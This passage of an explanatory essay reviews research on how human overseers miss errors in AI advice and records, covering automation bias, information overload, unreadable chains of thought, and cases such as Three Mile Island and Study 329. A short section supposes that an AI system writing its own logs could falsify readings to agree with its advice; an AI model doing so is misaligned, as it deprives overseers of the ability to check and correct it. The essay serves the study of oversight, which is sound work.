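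Most of the experiments so far used students, and experts might do better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right or wrong |
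|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% or 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% or 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% or 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong while able to see the mammogram. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians also followed wrong advice from a large language model.

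Other evidence on experts is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the four studies in its collection that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks suited to their work. Several of the studies that did find it paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the published effect therefore probably comes from people who had little reason to try. This doesn't easily explain the mammography results, because the radiologists were doing a version of their own job.

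People may resist wrong advice better if they have already made up their minds. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before they saw any AI feedback. Incorrect feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the United States Military Academy at West Point and the general public, and its participants also made an identification before seeing advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, even though some rounds hid a feature needed to check the advice. These effects are much smaller than the one in mammography, which supports Sterz and colleagues' suggestion that overseers should form a view before seeing the system's output. But the tasks were very different, and a proper test would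 have to vary, within a single task, whether people form a view before or after seeing the advice.

### Faults without an adversary

The life-support aid and the plant's alarm system could be wrong, but neither could change the readings. The heat image always showed the container's true condition, and the nitrogen flow always contradicted the wrong diagnosis. An AI system that writes its own logs could supply readings that agree with its advice. A perfectly attentive student would have caught every error in these experiments, but an equally attentive official might not if the records were falsified.

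The faults were also simple. There were nine kinds, and the students had spent hours learning which two to four readings would confirm each one. An official with forty boxes of records about a dam has no list of which pages to check, and she may have to read many irrelevant ones before she finds what she needs.

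## Experiments on reading more evidence and harder evidence

The official would have forty boxes of records to read, and she may lack the skill to understand some of them. Psychologists have tested the effect of volume by giving experts more and more facts about the same question. They have tested skill by observing what people miss in difficult material, including material about how an AI system works.

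### More facts and more confidence

In 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic described an experiment on information overload, which occurs when more information makes decisions worse or teaches people less, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. He gave eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' records, a list of 88 facts, such as the weight a horse would carry and its jockey's record. Each handicapper picked the five facts he would most want to know, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want.

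*Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, reports that the handicappers then predicted 40 past races, with nothing to identify the horses. Each man predicted every race four times, first with his five favourite facts, then with 10, 20 and finally all 40, and stated his confidence each time. On average, their accuracy stayed the same as they got more facts, but their confidence rose steadily.

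Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of these studies in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). Experts on college football predicted games without knowing which teams were playing. They received 30 measures of each team's performance, such as the average yards gained, in five sets of six, and made a new prediction after each set. The racing figures below come from *Additional information*, a chapter on decision making.

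| Experiment | Facts per horse or team | Winners picked correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse races | 5 | 17% | 19% |
| Horse races | 10 | 17% | 24% |
| Horse races | 40 | 17% | Over 30% |
| Football | 6 | 63% | 68% |
| Football | 30 | 67% | 79% |

The football experts became slightly more accurate, but their overconfidence rose from 5 percentage points to 12. Suppose an overseer acts only when she is at least 75% sure. With the experts' average confidence and accuracy, she would hold back after seeing six measures and act after seeing 30, when she would still be wrong a third of the time.

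The racing result doesn't show that the extra facts were worthless. The handicappers had first picked the five facts they most wanted, so the later ones were those they considered less important. With eight people and 40 races, the experiment also had only 320 predictions for each amount of information, so it could easily have missed a gain of three or four points. Three people became less accurate with more facts, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. The text of Slovic's talk, which Big Al (2020) reposted in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, gives a clearer sign of overload. When the handicappers judged a race a second time, they often changed their rankings, and they did so more when they had more information.

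Extra information can also make people less accurate. *The illusion of knowledge*, by Hall, Ariss and Todorov, reports four experiments in which people predicted basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also learned the teams' names. Those who knew the names were more confident and less accurate. An AI system's good name might likewise distract an official from the figures in front of her.

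In three studies reported in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, by contrast, participants who collected more information before making an estimate did better. They had varying control over how much they collected. The more open-minded participants tended to collect more, and they may also have been better at using it. Still, an official who can choose which document to open next is somewhat like these participants, whereas Slovic's handicappers received the next batch of information whether or not they had a use for it.

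### When an extra fact is useful

The chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence offers an explanation that fits most of these results. An analyst's judgment depends on which factors she believes matter and what values she assigns to the most important ones. New information improves the judgment if it corrects either of these. Most of what analysts receive is further detail on factors they have already considered, or facts about minor ones. This material adds very little accuracy, but it raises their confidence because so much of it seems to support their conclusion.

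More data therefore helps most when people agree on how to interpret it. The chapter's example is the combat readiness of a military division. Analysts assess it with established procedures, so accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. Political forecasting has no such procedures, and two analysts with the same reports may disagree. The official's work includes both kinds of question. If the rules require every spillway gate to have passed an inspection within the last year, a missing certificate is enough for her to conclude that they haven't been met. But when she has to decide whether a plan takes too much risk with a wet winter, ten more years of gauge readings may only make her more confident in what she already thought.

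Asking an official afterwards which evidence she used won't reveal much. In one experiment, stock-market analysts predicted the prices of 50 securities and then said how much weight they had given each factor. A statistical model fitted to their predictions described their decisions better than their own explanations did, and at least seven other experiments in various fields had the same result. The experts relied on a few factors but believed they had used many. An official might likewise base a decision on two or three pages and then sincerely sign a statement that she considered the whole file.

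### Overall scores and detailed ratings

*Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment on how much a summary should condense. For each of two jobs, the 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, and some participants were told that it used AI. Half of the participants saw one percentage score for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it didn't recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening pages with more detail.

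The two groups did about equally well. On average, people who saw one score picked 4.17 of the five best applicants for the first job and 4.26 for the second, compared with 4.28 and 4.43 for those who saw three ratings. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper still recommends less condensed data, but its results don't support that recommendation. Both groups averaged over four out of five, so there was little room for either to do better.

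The pages people opened mattered more than what the first screen displayed. Those who visited more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second, but they may have chosen better for other reasons. People warned about errors opened about 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with 8 in the control group, but their choices were not significantly better. Telling participants that they were legally responsible for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked.

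### Experts looking for something else

An overseer with the right file open and the training to read it can still miss something large. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each radiologist examined five scans, each with 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

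Twenty of the 24 didn't report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for this failure to notice something obvious while busy with an unrelated task.

Some students in the life-support experiments had done the same, but a wrong automated diagnosis had misled them, whereas nobody had misled the radiologists. The radiologists were looking for nodules, which show up bright on these scans, and the gorilla was dark. A gorilla is an absurd thing to find in a lung, so the experiment may exaggerate how often radiologists miss things that matter. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of this research, describes other experiments whose unexpected findings do matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. It also mentions that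 noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others.

This complicates the advice to give the official a list of things to check. A list helps her find what is on it, but she may then miss a serious problem that isn't listed. If she is looking for faulty gauges, she may also stop too soon after finding one. A second reader with a different list, or no list, would offer some protection.

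### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct an AI model's mistakes better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

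One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was much too high because its formula didn't account for that unusual combination. People who could see the formula had the cause of the error on their screens, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't see the formula. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole country, had the same result.

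Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload might have caused people studying the formula to overlook the bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and among them the gap between those with and without the formula essentially disappeared. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model at all, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This comparison is weaker because the experiments also differed in other ways, but it agrees with experiments in which wrong AI advice had less effect on people who interpreted an image before seeing the advice.

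In this task, everyone already had the facts about the apartment that could expose the mistake. The formula added information about the model's internals that was about as readable as such information can be, and it seems to have drawn attention away from those facts. An official who opens a file on how the AI forecasts inflows may likewise pay too little attention to a dam inspection report on the next page.

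People who saw the two-fact version of the formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Seeing the formula didn't help people notice when the model was wrong, but being able to predict its output might help someone decide where to use it.

### Source passages and AI explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) makes a comparison more directly relevant to the official, between reading the sources and reading an AI's account of them. In the study, 80 people, in five groups of 16, judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked out by a search program, nearly 1,900 words in all. Another saw a verdict and a short explanation from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time,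 which had been given the same paragraphs.

People with only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those with the passages were right 73% of the time and took about 2.5 minutes per claim, while those with the explanation were right 74% of the time and took 1 minute. These averages combine very different results for claims the AI had judged correctly and claims it had got wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
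|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Source passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than people given no evidence. Adding the passages didn't reliably fix this, although people given both took 2.7 minutes and evidently read the passages. Showing people AI arguments for and against the claim prevented most of the harm, but it also removed much of the benefit of a correct explanation, because the model could write a convincing argument for the wrong side.

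The passages helped people catch the AI's errors less than the table may suggest. Where the AI was wrong, people with passages were right 54% of the time, hardly better than the 49% for people with no evidence. These claims may have been harder. The passages' main advantage was that they didn't push readers towards the wrong answer. The AI's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so a person who accepted all of them without checking would have caught none of its errors but would still have been right more often than the average reader of either passages or explanations.

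A program had chosen the passages, so readers still depended on its selection of the evidence. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence. The AI's accuracy was 68% on those claims and 80% on the others, and people given the passages also did worse on the claims with missing evidence.

GPT-3.5 is far out of date, and current models make fewer mistakes about Wikipedia articles. The experiment is still useful for measuring how people respond to a fluent but wrong explanation.

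### Trusting one's own evidence too much

Later experiments also found the opposite mistake. In Krass's interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), the economist Alex Moehring described two experiments in which people examined a case themselves and also saw a probability estimate, without an explanation, from an AI classification program. When the program's confidence about a statement was very high, fact-checkers did worse than the program would have done alone, because they sometimes overruled it even at 95%. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, as the football and racing experiments would suggest.

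The other experiment involved more than 225 radiologists and an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. Seeing its estimate didn't improve their accuracy on average. They gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI was uncertain, its estimate made them less accurate.

The official could easily make this second error. Suppose she first thinks a leak is as likely as not, and a high gauge reading then raises the odds of a leak to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI then reports a probable leak based on the same reading. If she counts the report as a second piece of evidence of equal strength, she raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, although she has learned nothing new. Opening the raw data can help her avoid this, but only if she can tell which data the AI used.

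### Following a model's written reasoning

A chain of thought looks like the most readable of an AI system's records because the model writes it in ordinary sentences. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which of those sentences affect which others.

The researchers took 30 chains of thought in which two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence and had the model write a later sentence again with randomness switched off. If the meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, participants had to pick which one of four earlier sentences would change a marked target sentence if deleted. They also saw how the changed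 sentence would begin.

Readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reader scored 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. They also tended to make the same mistakes. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time.

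The paper illustrates the test with a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. It changed when the researchers deleted a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though an obvious guess is that it depends on an earlier sentence giving the distance. Without the remark, the model began to plan what it should work out first.

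That dependence is real but fairly shallow. The remark affected what the model wrote next, but the test didn't measure whether it affected the final answer. The method can also miss facts the model relies on. The distance appears in the problem as well as in the chain of thought, so deleting one mention of it may change nothing even if the calculation uses it. The result is therefore good evidence that people can't tell just by reading how one sentence led to another, but much weaker evidence about whether they can understand why a model reached its answer.

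It also doesn't rule out other uses of a chain of thought. If the AI wrote that it was skipping the dam inspection report to save time, the official could act on that without knowing which later sentences it influenced. She would have less justification for concluding that the plan was safe because the whole chain of thought made sense, and the wording is so familiar that she may not realise she is guessing.

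### When source evidence beats an explanation

The passages in Si and colleagues' experiment were short and in plain English, a search program had chosen them for their relevance, and each claim was narrow enough for a few sentences to settle. Even under these favourable conditions, the passages helped more than an explanation only when the explanation was wrong. Whether to prefer them therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

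Suppose the AI recommends approving 100 release orders and is right about 95 of them, and people respond as they did in that experiment. Giving the official the sources instead of an explanation would let her catch about one more of the five bad orders, but she would also wrongly block about eight more good ones. The sources are better only if approving a bad order does more than eight times the harm of blocking a good one. With the harms set earlier, 20 for approving a bad order and 1 for blocking a good one, the sources are better until the AI is right about 98% of the time. At 98%, sources, explanations and approving everything unread all lead to roughly the same loss, and above that she would do best to approve everything. These figures rest on 16 people per group judging general-knowledge claims, and they leave out her reading time, which would favour the explanation. But they support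 the same conclusion as the attention models.

Sources lose their advantage when the relevant page is missing, when it is one among thousands, or when the reader lacks the skill to interpret it, as some of the medical students did with the drug reference. An explanation can make such evidence usable, but the reader needs some way to check the explanation.

When the explanation was wrong, people who had both the source passages and the explanation did no better than people who had only the passages. This counts against the obvious compromise of showing the official both. Letting her judge the source before she sees the explanation might work better for an order that depends on one inspection report. If the order depends on forty boxes of documents, someone has to find the report first, and she can't tell from the page she is given whether a more important document is still in the boxes.

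## Records that were opened: who read them and what they found

In the experiments, researchers asked people to judge something and gave them easy access to the evidence. Investors, legislators and plant operators have to decide for themselves what to read and how to interpret it, usually while they have other work to do.

### Annual reports that few people download

Every public company in the United States must file an annual report (10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes it immediately in EDGAR, a free online database. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) used EDGAR's server logs from 2003 to 2012 to count how often investors requested these reports. The average listed company's report drew 28.4 requests in total on the day of filing and the day after. The median company's report drew nine on the filing day, according to a passage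 from the paper quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018). The numbers were only slightly different for companies without publicly traded shares, so having shareholders seems to add few readers.

The logs don't record everything investors read. Li and Sun note in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that investors also get company information from Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance and companies' own websites. Such services often condense the accounts into preset categories, which can misclassify items. Their users therefore rely on someone else's interpretation, even though the original accounts are free and easy to open.

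Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, found that the average user opened the EDGAR database only a few times a quarter, while a few used it almost daily and looked at many filings. In principle, those few readers might be enough. If specialists spot bad news and sell, the share price falls, and investors who read nothing still trade at a price that reflects the filing.

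Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, tested whether prices respond this way. They compared the wording and structure of companies' quarterly and annual reports over time. An investor who bought shares in companies whose reports had hardly changed, and bet against companies whose reports had changed a lot, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard measures of risk would explain, or over 22% a year. Changes in the annual reports also predicted later earnings, news and even bankruptcies. Yet share prices didn't react when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as investors gradually understood the changes.

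The 22% return is the best result from several versions of the strategy, and anyone who tried it today might earn much less. Some earlier researchers also found a weak reaction to changed wording and suggested that the reports had become less informative. The bankruptcies are evidence against that explanation because they show that the changes did contain a warning.

Investors were slow to notice these changes, even though they could have profited from them. The length of the reports may be one reason. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that annual reports were more than six times as long in 2014 as in 1995. Persson's model of flooding would predict less reading as documents grow, though companies may have had innocent reasons for writing more. Investors also have to compare this year's report with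 last year's, line by line, to see what changed.

This is the same problem as the two sluice gauges, where neither column meant anything without the other. A program that marks the changed sentences would solve much of it, and the reader could check each one against the originals in seconds. The official could use the same program on dam inspections, where the important fact may be that an engineer wrote "satisfactory" last year and left the word out this year. She would still have to decide what the omission meant. NBER reports that more than 86% of the changes in company filings were negative in tone, perhaps because companies fear lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news. A changed sentence therefore doesn't always indicate serious trouble.

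### The estimate that most senators left unread

On 11 October 2002, the US Senate voted to authorise war against Iraq. About ten days earlier, the intelligence agencies had finished a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. The classified document was 92 pages long, and any senator could read it.

Counts of how many senators read the full National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq differ widely. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, cites a 2004 *Washington Post* report that no more than six had read past the five-page summary. The figure came from congressional aides who guarded the document. In 2007, The Hill asked the senators themselves for its article *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Twenty-two said they had read the whole document, the offices of 38 said they hadn't or couldn't recall, and the rest declined to comment or didn't reply.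 The Senate Intelligence Committee says nobody kept a record. Jackson suspects that 22 is too high, since by 2007 it was embarrassing to have voted without reading the document. A former senior committee aide told The Hill that the number was certainly below ten.

Most of those who hadn't read the full document had staff memos, and the director of central intelligence and members of the cabinet had briefed them. John Kerry, who voted for the war, read only the summary because, he said, he had heard the contents directly from senior officials, who were part of the administration asking for his vote.

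The summary that senators saw of the prewar intelligence estimate on Iraq expressed more certainty than the body of the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) includes interviews with analysts who had worked on the estimate. One said that the summary's statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess", as some of the body did. Another objected to the claim that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry "primarily" for weapons. A State Department analyst admitted that the agencies had failed to make the summary match the body, and worried about this because many readers read only the summary.

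Members of the public had only a white paper, which the agencies adapted from the summary. It lost more of the doubts.

| Subject | Classified summary | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Biological agents | The agencies judge that Iraq has some | Iraq has some, with possible use against the US added |
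| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they probably aren't for a nuclear programme | Some unnamed specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
| Nuclear weapons this decade | The State Department's intelligence bureau offers another view | No other view mentioned |

The white paper also described a drone that most analysts thought Iraq probably intended for biological weapons, but it left out a footnote in which Air Force intelligence disagreed. In both the drone and tube disputes, the dissenters were the government's main experts on the subject.

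Most agencies believed that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but even readers of the classified version couldn't tell from the word "most" that two of these agencies mainly collect intelligence and don't weigh every kind of source. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the four agencies that do were evenly split.

The officer in charge of the white paper said he had asked for "we" to be removed as a matter of style, because the document might appear without a named author. That explanation is weak, because a similar paper from 1998 almost never used "we" and still conveyed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently". *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Jay Rockefeller, then the committee's vice chairman, found it significant that every change made Iraq look more dangerous. However, deleting hedges can only make a text sound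 more certain, so the direction of the changes doesn't establish that anyone meant to mislead. The added words about an attack on the US are harder to explain as carelessness. Committee staff asked the director of central intelligence and the acting head of the council that produced the estimate who had inserted them, and neither knew.

The committee could compare the two versions because it had both, but the public could not. According to the National Security Archive (2004), the copy of the estimate that the CIA released that year had text on only 14 of its 93 pages.

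It isn't clear that more reading would have changed the vote. Bob Graham, then chairman of the Intelligence Committee, read the full estimate, found it full of dissent and voted against the war. Patrick Leahy also read it and voted against, but Joe Biden read it and voted in favour, and Pat Roberts believed after reading it that Iraq had the weapons. Russ Feingold, who saw only a draft during a closed hearing, remained unconvinced after the briefings. Senators chose whether to read the estimate, so those who did may have been more doubtful to begin with.

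### Behind the estimate

A senator who read all 92 pages would have seen only a summary of the evidence, which consisted of reports from informants, intercepted messages and satellite images. After the invasion, the agencies gave the committee's staff about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports, and later over 30,000 more. The staff, many of them former intelligence analysts, spent twelve months on this material and interviewed more than 200 people. Roberts, by then the committee's chairman, summed up the result by calling the agencies' assessments "unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available evidence".

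That is nearly 500 pages of evidence for each page of the estimate. No senator could have read them in ten days. The staff also knew by then that nobody had found the weapons. They tried to set this aside, but it must have made the weak points easier to see. Even so, one of their methods would work for an overseer who doesn't yet know the outcome. They checked each conclusion against the reports that supposedly supported it, asked for more support where they found too little, and then asked the agencies for anything that contradicted it. An official could make the same requests about the three or four claims on which a reservoir plan depends.

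Before the Iraq war, people at the Pentagon had read the reports behind the intelligence summaries, with a worse outcome. Officials there were dissatisfied with the CIA's analysis of possible links between Iraq and al-Qaida. In 2002 a small group in a policy office, including two naval reserve intelligence officers and an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency, reviewed the reports themselves. The analyst found some from the 1990s that she thought later assessments had neglected. She praised the evidence in a CIA paper on the links but advised her superiors that the CIA's interpretation "ought to be ignored".

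In August the group briefed the secretary of defense on a decade of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaida. Its list of known contacts included a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, later concluded that the evidence didn't support the report of that meeting. The group had the raw data, relevant training and several months, but it worked for people who already suspected a link, and a large collection of ambiguous reports will contain some support for almost any suspicion. The CIA had a similar problem. One of its offices took what it called a "purposefully aggressive" approach to the same reporting, while another insisted on confirmation from several sources, and they couldn't agree on a joint paper.

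### The valve at Three Mile Island

During the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misjudged what was happening for more than two hours, even though they had every reason to get it right and the decisive readings were within a few steps of where they stood.

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that had opened the valve was off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but nothing in the light's circuit measured the valve's position.

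Cooling water poured out for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, in the first 100 minutes. If the operators had known about the valve, they could have closed a backup valve, and the accident would have been a minor nuisance.

The temperature of the drain pipe behind the relief valve was better evidence than the light. One emergency procedure treated 200°F there as a sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the backup valve at 130°F. But a slight valve leak had kept the pipe well above 130°F for weeks, and operators had not closed the backup valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen earlier readings of about 198°F and occasionally a little more. When the temperature rose to about 230°F, as he remembered it, he assumed the pipe was still warm from the valve's normal opening. The plant's records show a peak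 of 285°F.

Zewe saw the number and had an explanation for it, unlike the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the life-support experiments. The explanation was plausible because the company had put up with a small fault for so long that an alarming reading had become normal. An overseer whose AI system produces a few odd log entries every day may learn to dismiss them in the same way, including one that signals a serious problem.

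Another pair of readings misled the crew. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, kept rising while the pressure fell. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill up, so they watched the level and concluded there was too much water. But water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam was pushing water up into the tank. The emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The crew turned one off and cut the other to less than 100. George Kunder, a senior engineer who arrived at 4:45, had never seen a high level together with low pressure, and neither had the others.

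Meanwhile, about a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one operator, Craig Faust, said later, because it gave him no useful information. Over the next hour, more data showed high water in the building's sump, unusual neutron counts and violently shaking pumps, all consistent with a leak. The crew dealt with each item separately, and when they didn't know where the water in the sump was coming from, they switched off the sump pumps.

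The operators finally closed the backup valve at 6:22, but accounts of why conflict. Leland Rogers, who worked for the reactor's manufacturer, remembered asking during a telephone call whether the valve was shut. One operator said at first one thing and then another about the reason: that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and that the crew couldn't think of anything else to try. If either Rogers's account or the one about the supervisor is right, the prompt came from someone who hadn't spent two hours with the readings. By then the core was badly damaged, and at one stage as much as two-thirds of it was out of the water.

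Regulators responded by improving both the raw data and its presentation. They required plants to show directly whether such valves were open. From November 1980, they also required a summary screen called the safety parameter display system. The US nuclear regulator (NRC, 1984) called for a concise, continuous display from which operators could judge the state of the plant, including core cooling and control of the nuclear reaction. The control room already had many panels of lights and gauges, and the display was meant to show the few variables that mattered most in an emergency.

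The summary displays also needed checking, because a utility's assurance that its display worked was evidently not enough. *Safety parameter display systems*, a review of their first ten years, reports that when the regulator's staff audited about 50 plants, roughly 70% of the displays that utilities had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement. The review also notes that the audits uncovered no serious safety concerns, so many of the failures may have been minor.

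Logs from an AI system can mislead in the same way as the valve light. A line that reads "gate 4 closed" might mean that a sensor confirmed the gate's position, or only that the system sent the instruction. The official can't tell which from the log alone. She needs to know what produced each entry, and for important actions she needs a measurement from equipment that the AI doesn't control, such as a flow gauge below the gate.

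### The reanalysis of Study 329

A team of researchers had much more time with the records of Study 329 and reversed its conclusion. The trial, sponsored by SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 paper presented the drug as effective and safe for this group.

According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an employee of a medical communications company wrote every draft of that paper from a summary of the final study report, with limited input from its named authors. The company sent the paper to doctors. Even those who read it carefully were reading a summary of a summary, written for a firm that was selling a drug.

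In 2015 Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues published *Restoring Study 329*, a new analysis based on the trial's own records. They had the full study report, data on individual patients and, according to The BMJ, 77,000 pages of case report forms. Clinicians fill in these forms for each participant during the trial, so they are about as close to the patient as a written record gets. GSK let the team see the data only through a remote desktop connection, and Jureidini and Nardo objected in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* (2014) that this was unsuitable for the work. The team spent about a thousand hours examining the forms of 93 participants, 34% of the total.

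That is roughly 11 hours per participant. At the same speed, one person working full time would need about a year and a half to read the forms of all 275. The team chose to read the forms of everyone who had withdrawn from the trial, and of some others they knew had become suicidal. This was a sensible way to find harm, but nobody can multiply their findings by three to estimate what the other forms contain.

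The original paper had counted 265 adverse events among patients on paroxetine, while the reanalysis counted 481. For suicidal and self-injurious behaviour, the count rose from 5 to 11, out of 93 patients who took the drug. Some of the difference came from how events were labelled. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* explains that the case forms let the team reclassify events that the company had put under milder headings, such as "mood lability" for suicidality. Rechecking the company's tables could not have revealed this, because the tables were correct given those labels. The team concluded that the trial showed neither that the drug worked nor that it was safe.

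The team wasn't neutral. Jureidini had already argued in 2008 that the trial was a failure on both counts, and he presumably expected to find problems. That expectation probably helps explain why anyone spent a thousand hours on someone else's forms, but it also raises the same worry as with the Pentagon group. The reanalysis is more convincing because the team published its methods and data so that others could disagree, and because a count of recorded self-harm leaves less room for interpretation than an informant's report of a meeting.

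The reanalysis gave doctors a corrected record, but it came 14 years after the paper that had misled them. People with legal powers had acted years earlier, using other evidence. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over the suppression and misreporting of its trials in children. In 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty to federal charges and pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered, among other things, the promotion of Paxil for children.

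### How rarely anyone reanalyses a trial

Henry writes in *Liberating the data from clinical trials* that trials are "rarely subject to independent reanalysis". Lack of access is only part of the reason. By November 2019, three large data-sharing platforms offered researchers data from about 8,000 trials. A search found 88 publications that had used these data, but only three were reanalyses, including one of Study 329. Most researchers apparently wanted the data to answer new questions, which helps a career more than checking someone else's results.

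Published reanalyses of trial data often reach different conclusions from the original analysis. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014) surveyed all those published up to March of that year. In 35% of them, the new analysis changed the conclusion about which or how many patients doctors should treat. Vedak (2014), in *Conclusions can change following reanalysis of randomized clinical trial data*, adds that independent teams were not significantly more likely to change the conclusion than the original authors. The 35% can't be applied to trials in general, because researchers have more reason to reanalyse a trial that looks doubtful, and more chance of publishing if they find something new.

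### One dataset and many answers

Experiments in which many teams analysed the same data show why a reanalysis can differ from the original without the original being wrong.

For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same records of football players and referees and asked them all whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, meaning slightly fewer red cards for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If light-skinned players got a red card in 40 of every 10,000 appearances, the lowest estimate would imply 36 for dark-skinned players, the median 52 and the highest 116.

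The teams had no obvious motive to mislead anyone, and they commented on one another's methods before finishing. Their expertise, their expectations about the answer and their colleagues' ratings of their methods explained little of the spread in their results. Much of the variation came from defensible choices, such as whether to adjust for a player's position or club. The 29 teams used 21 different sets of such factors.

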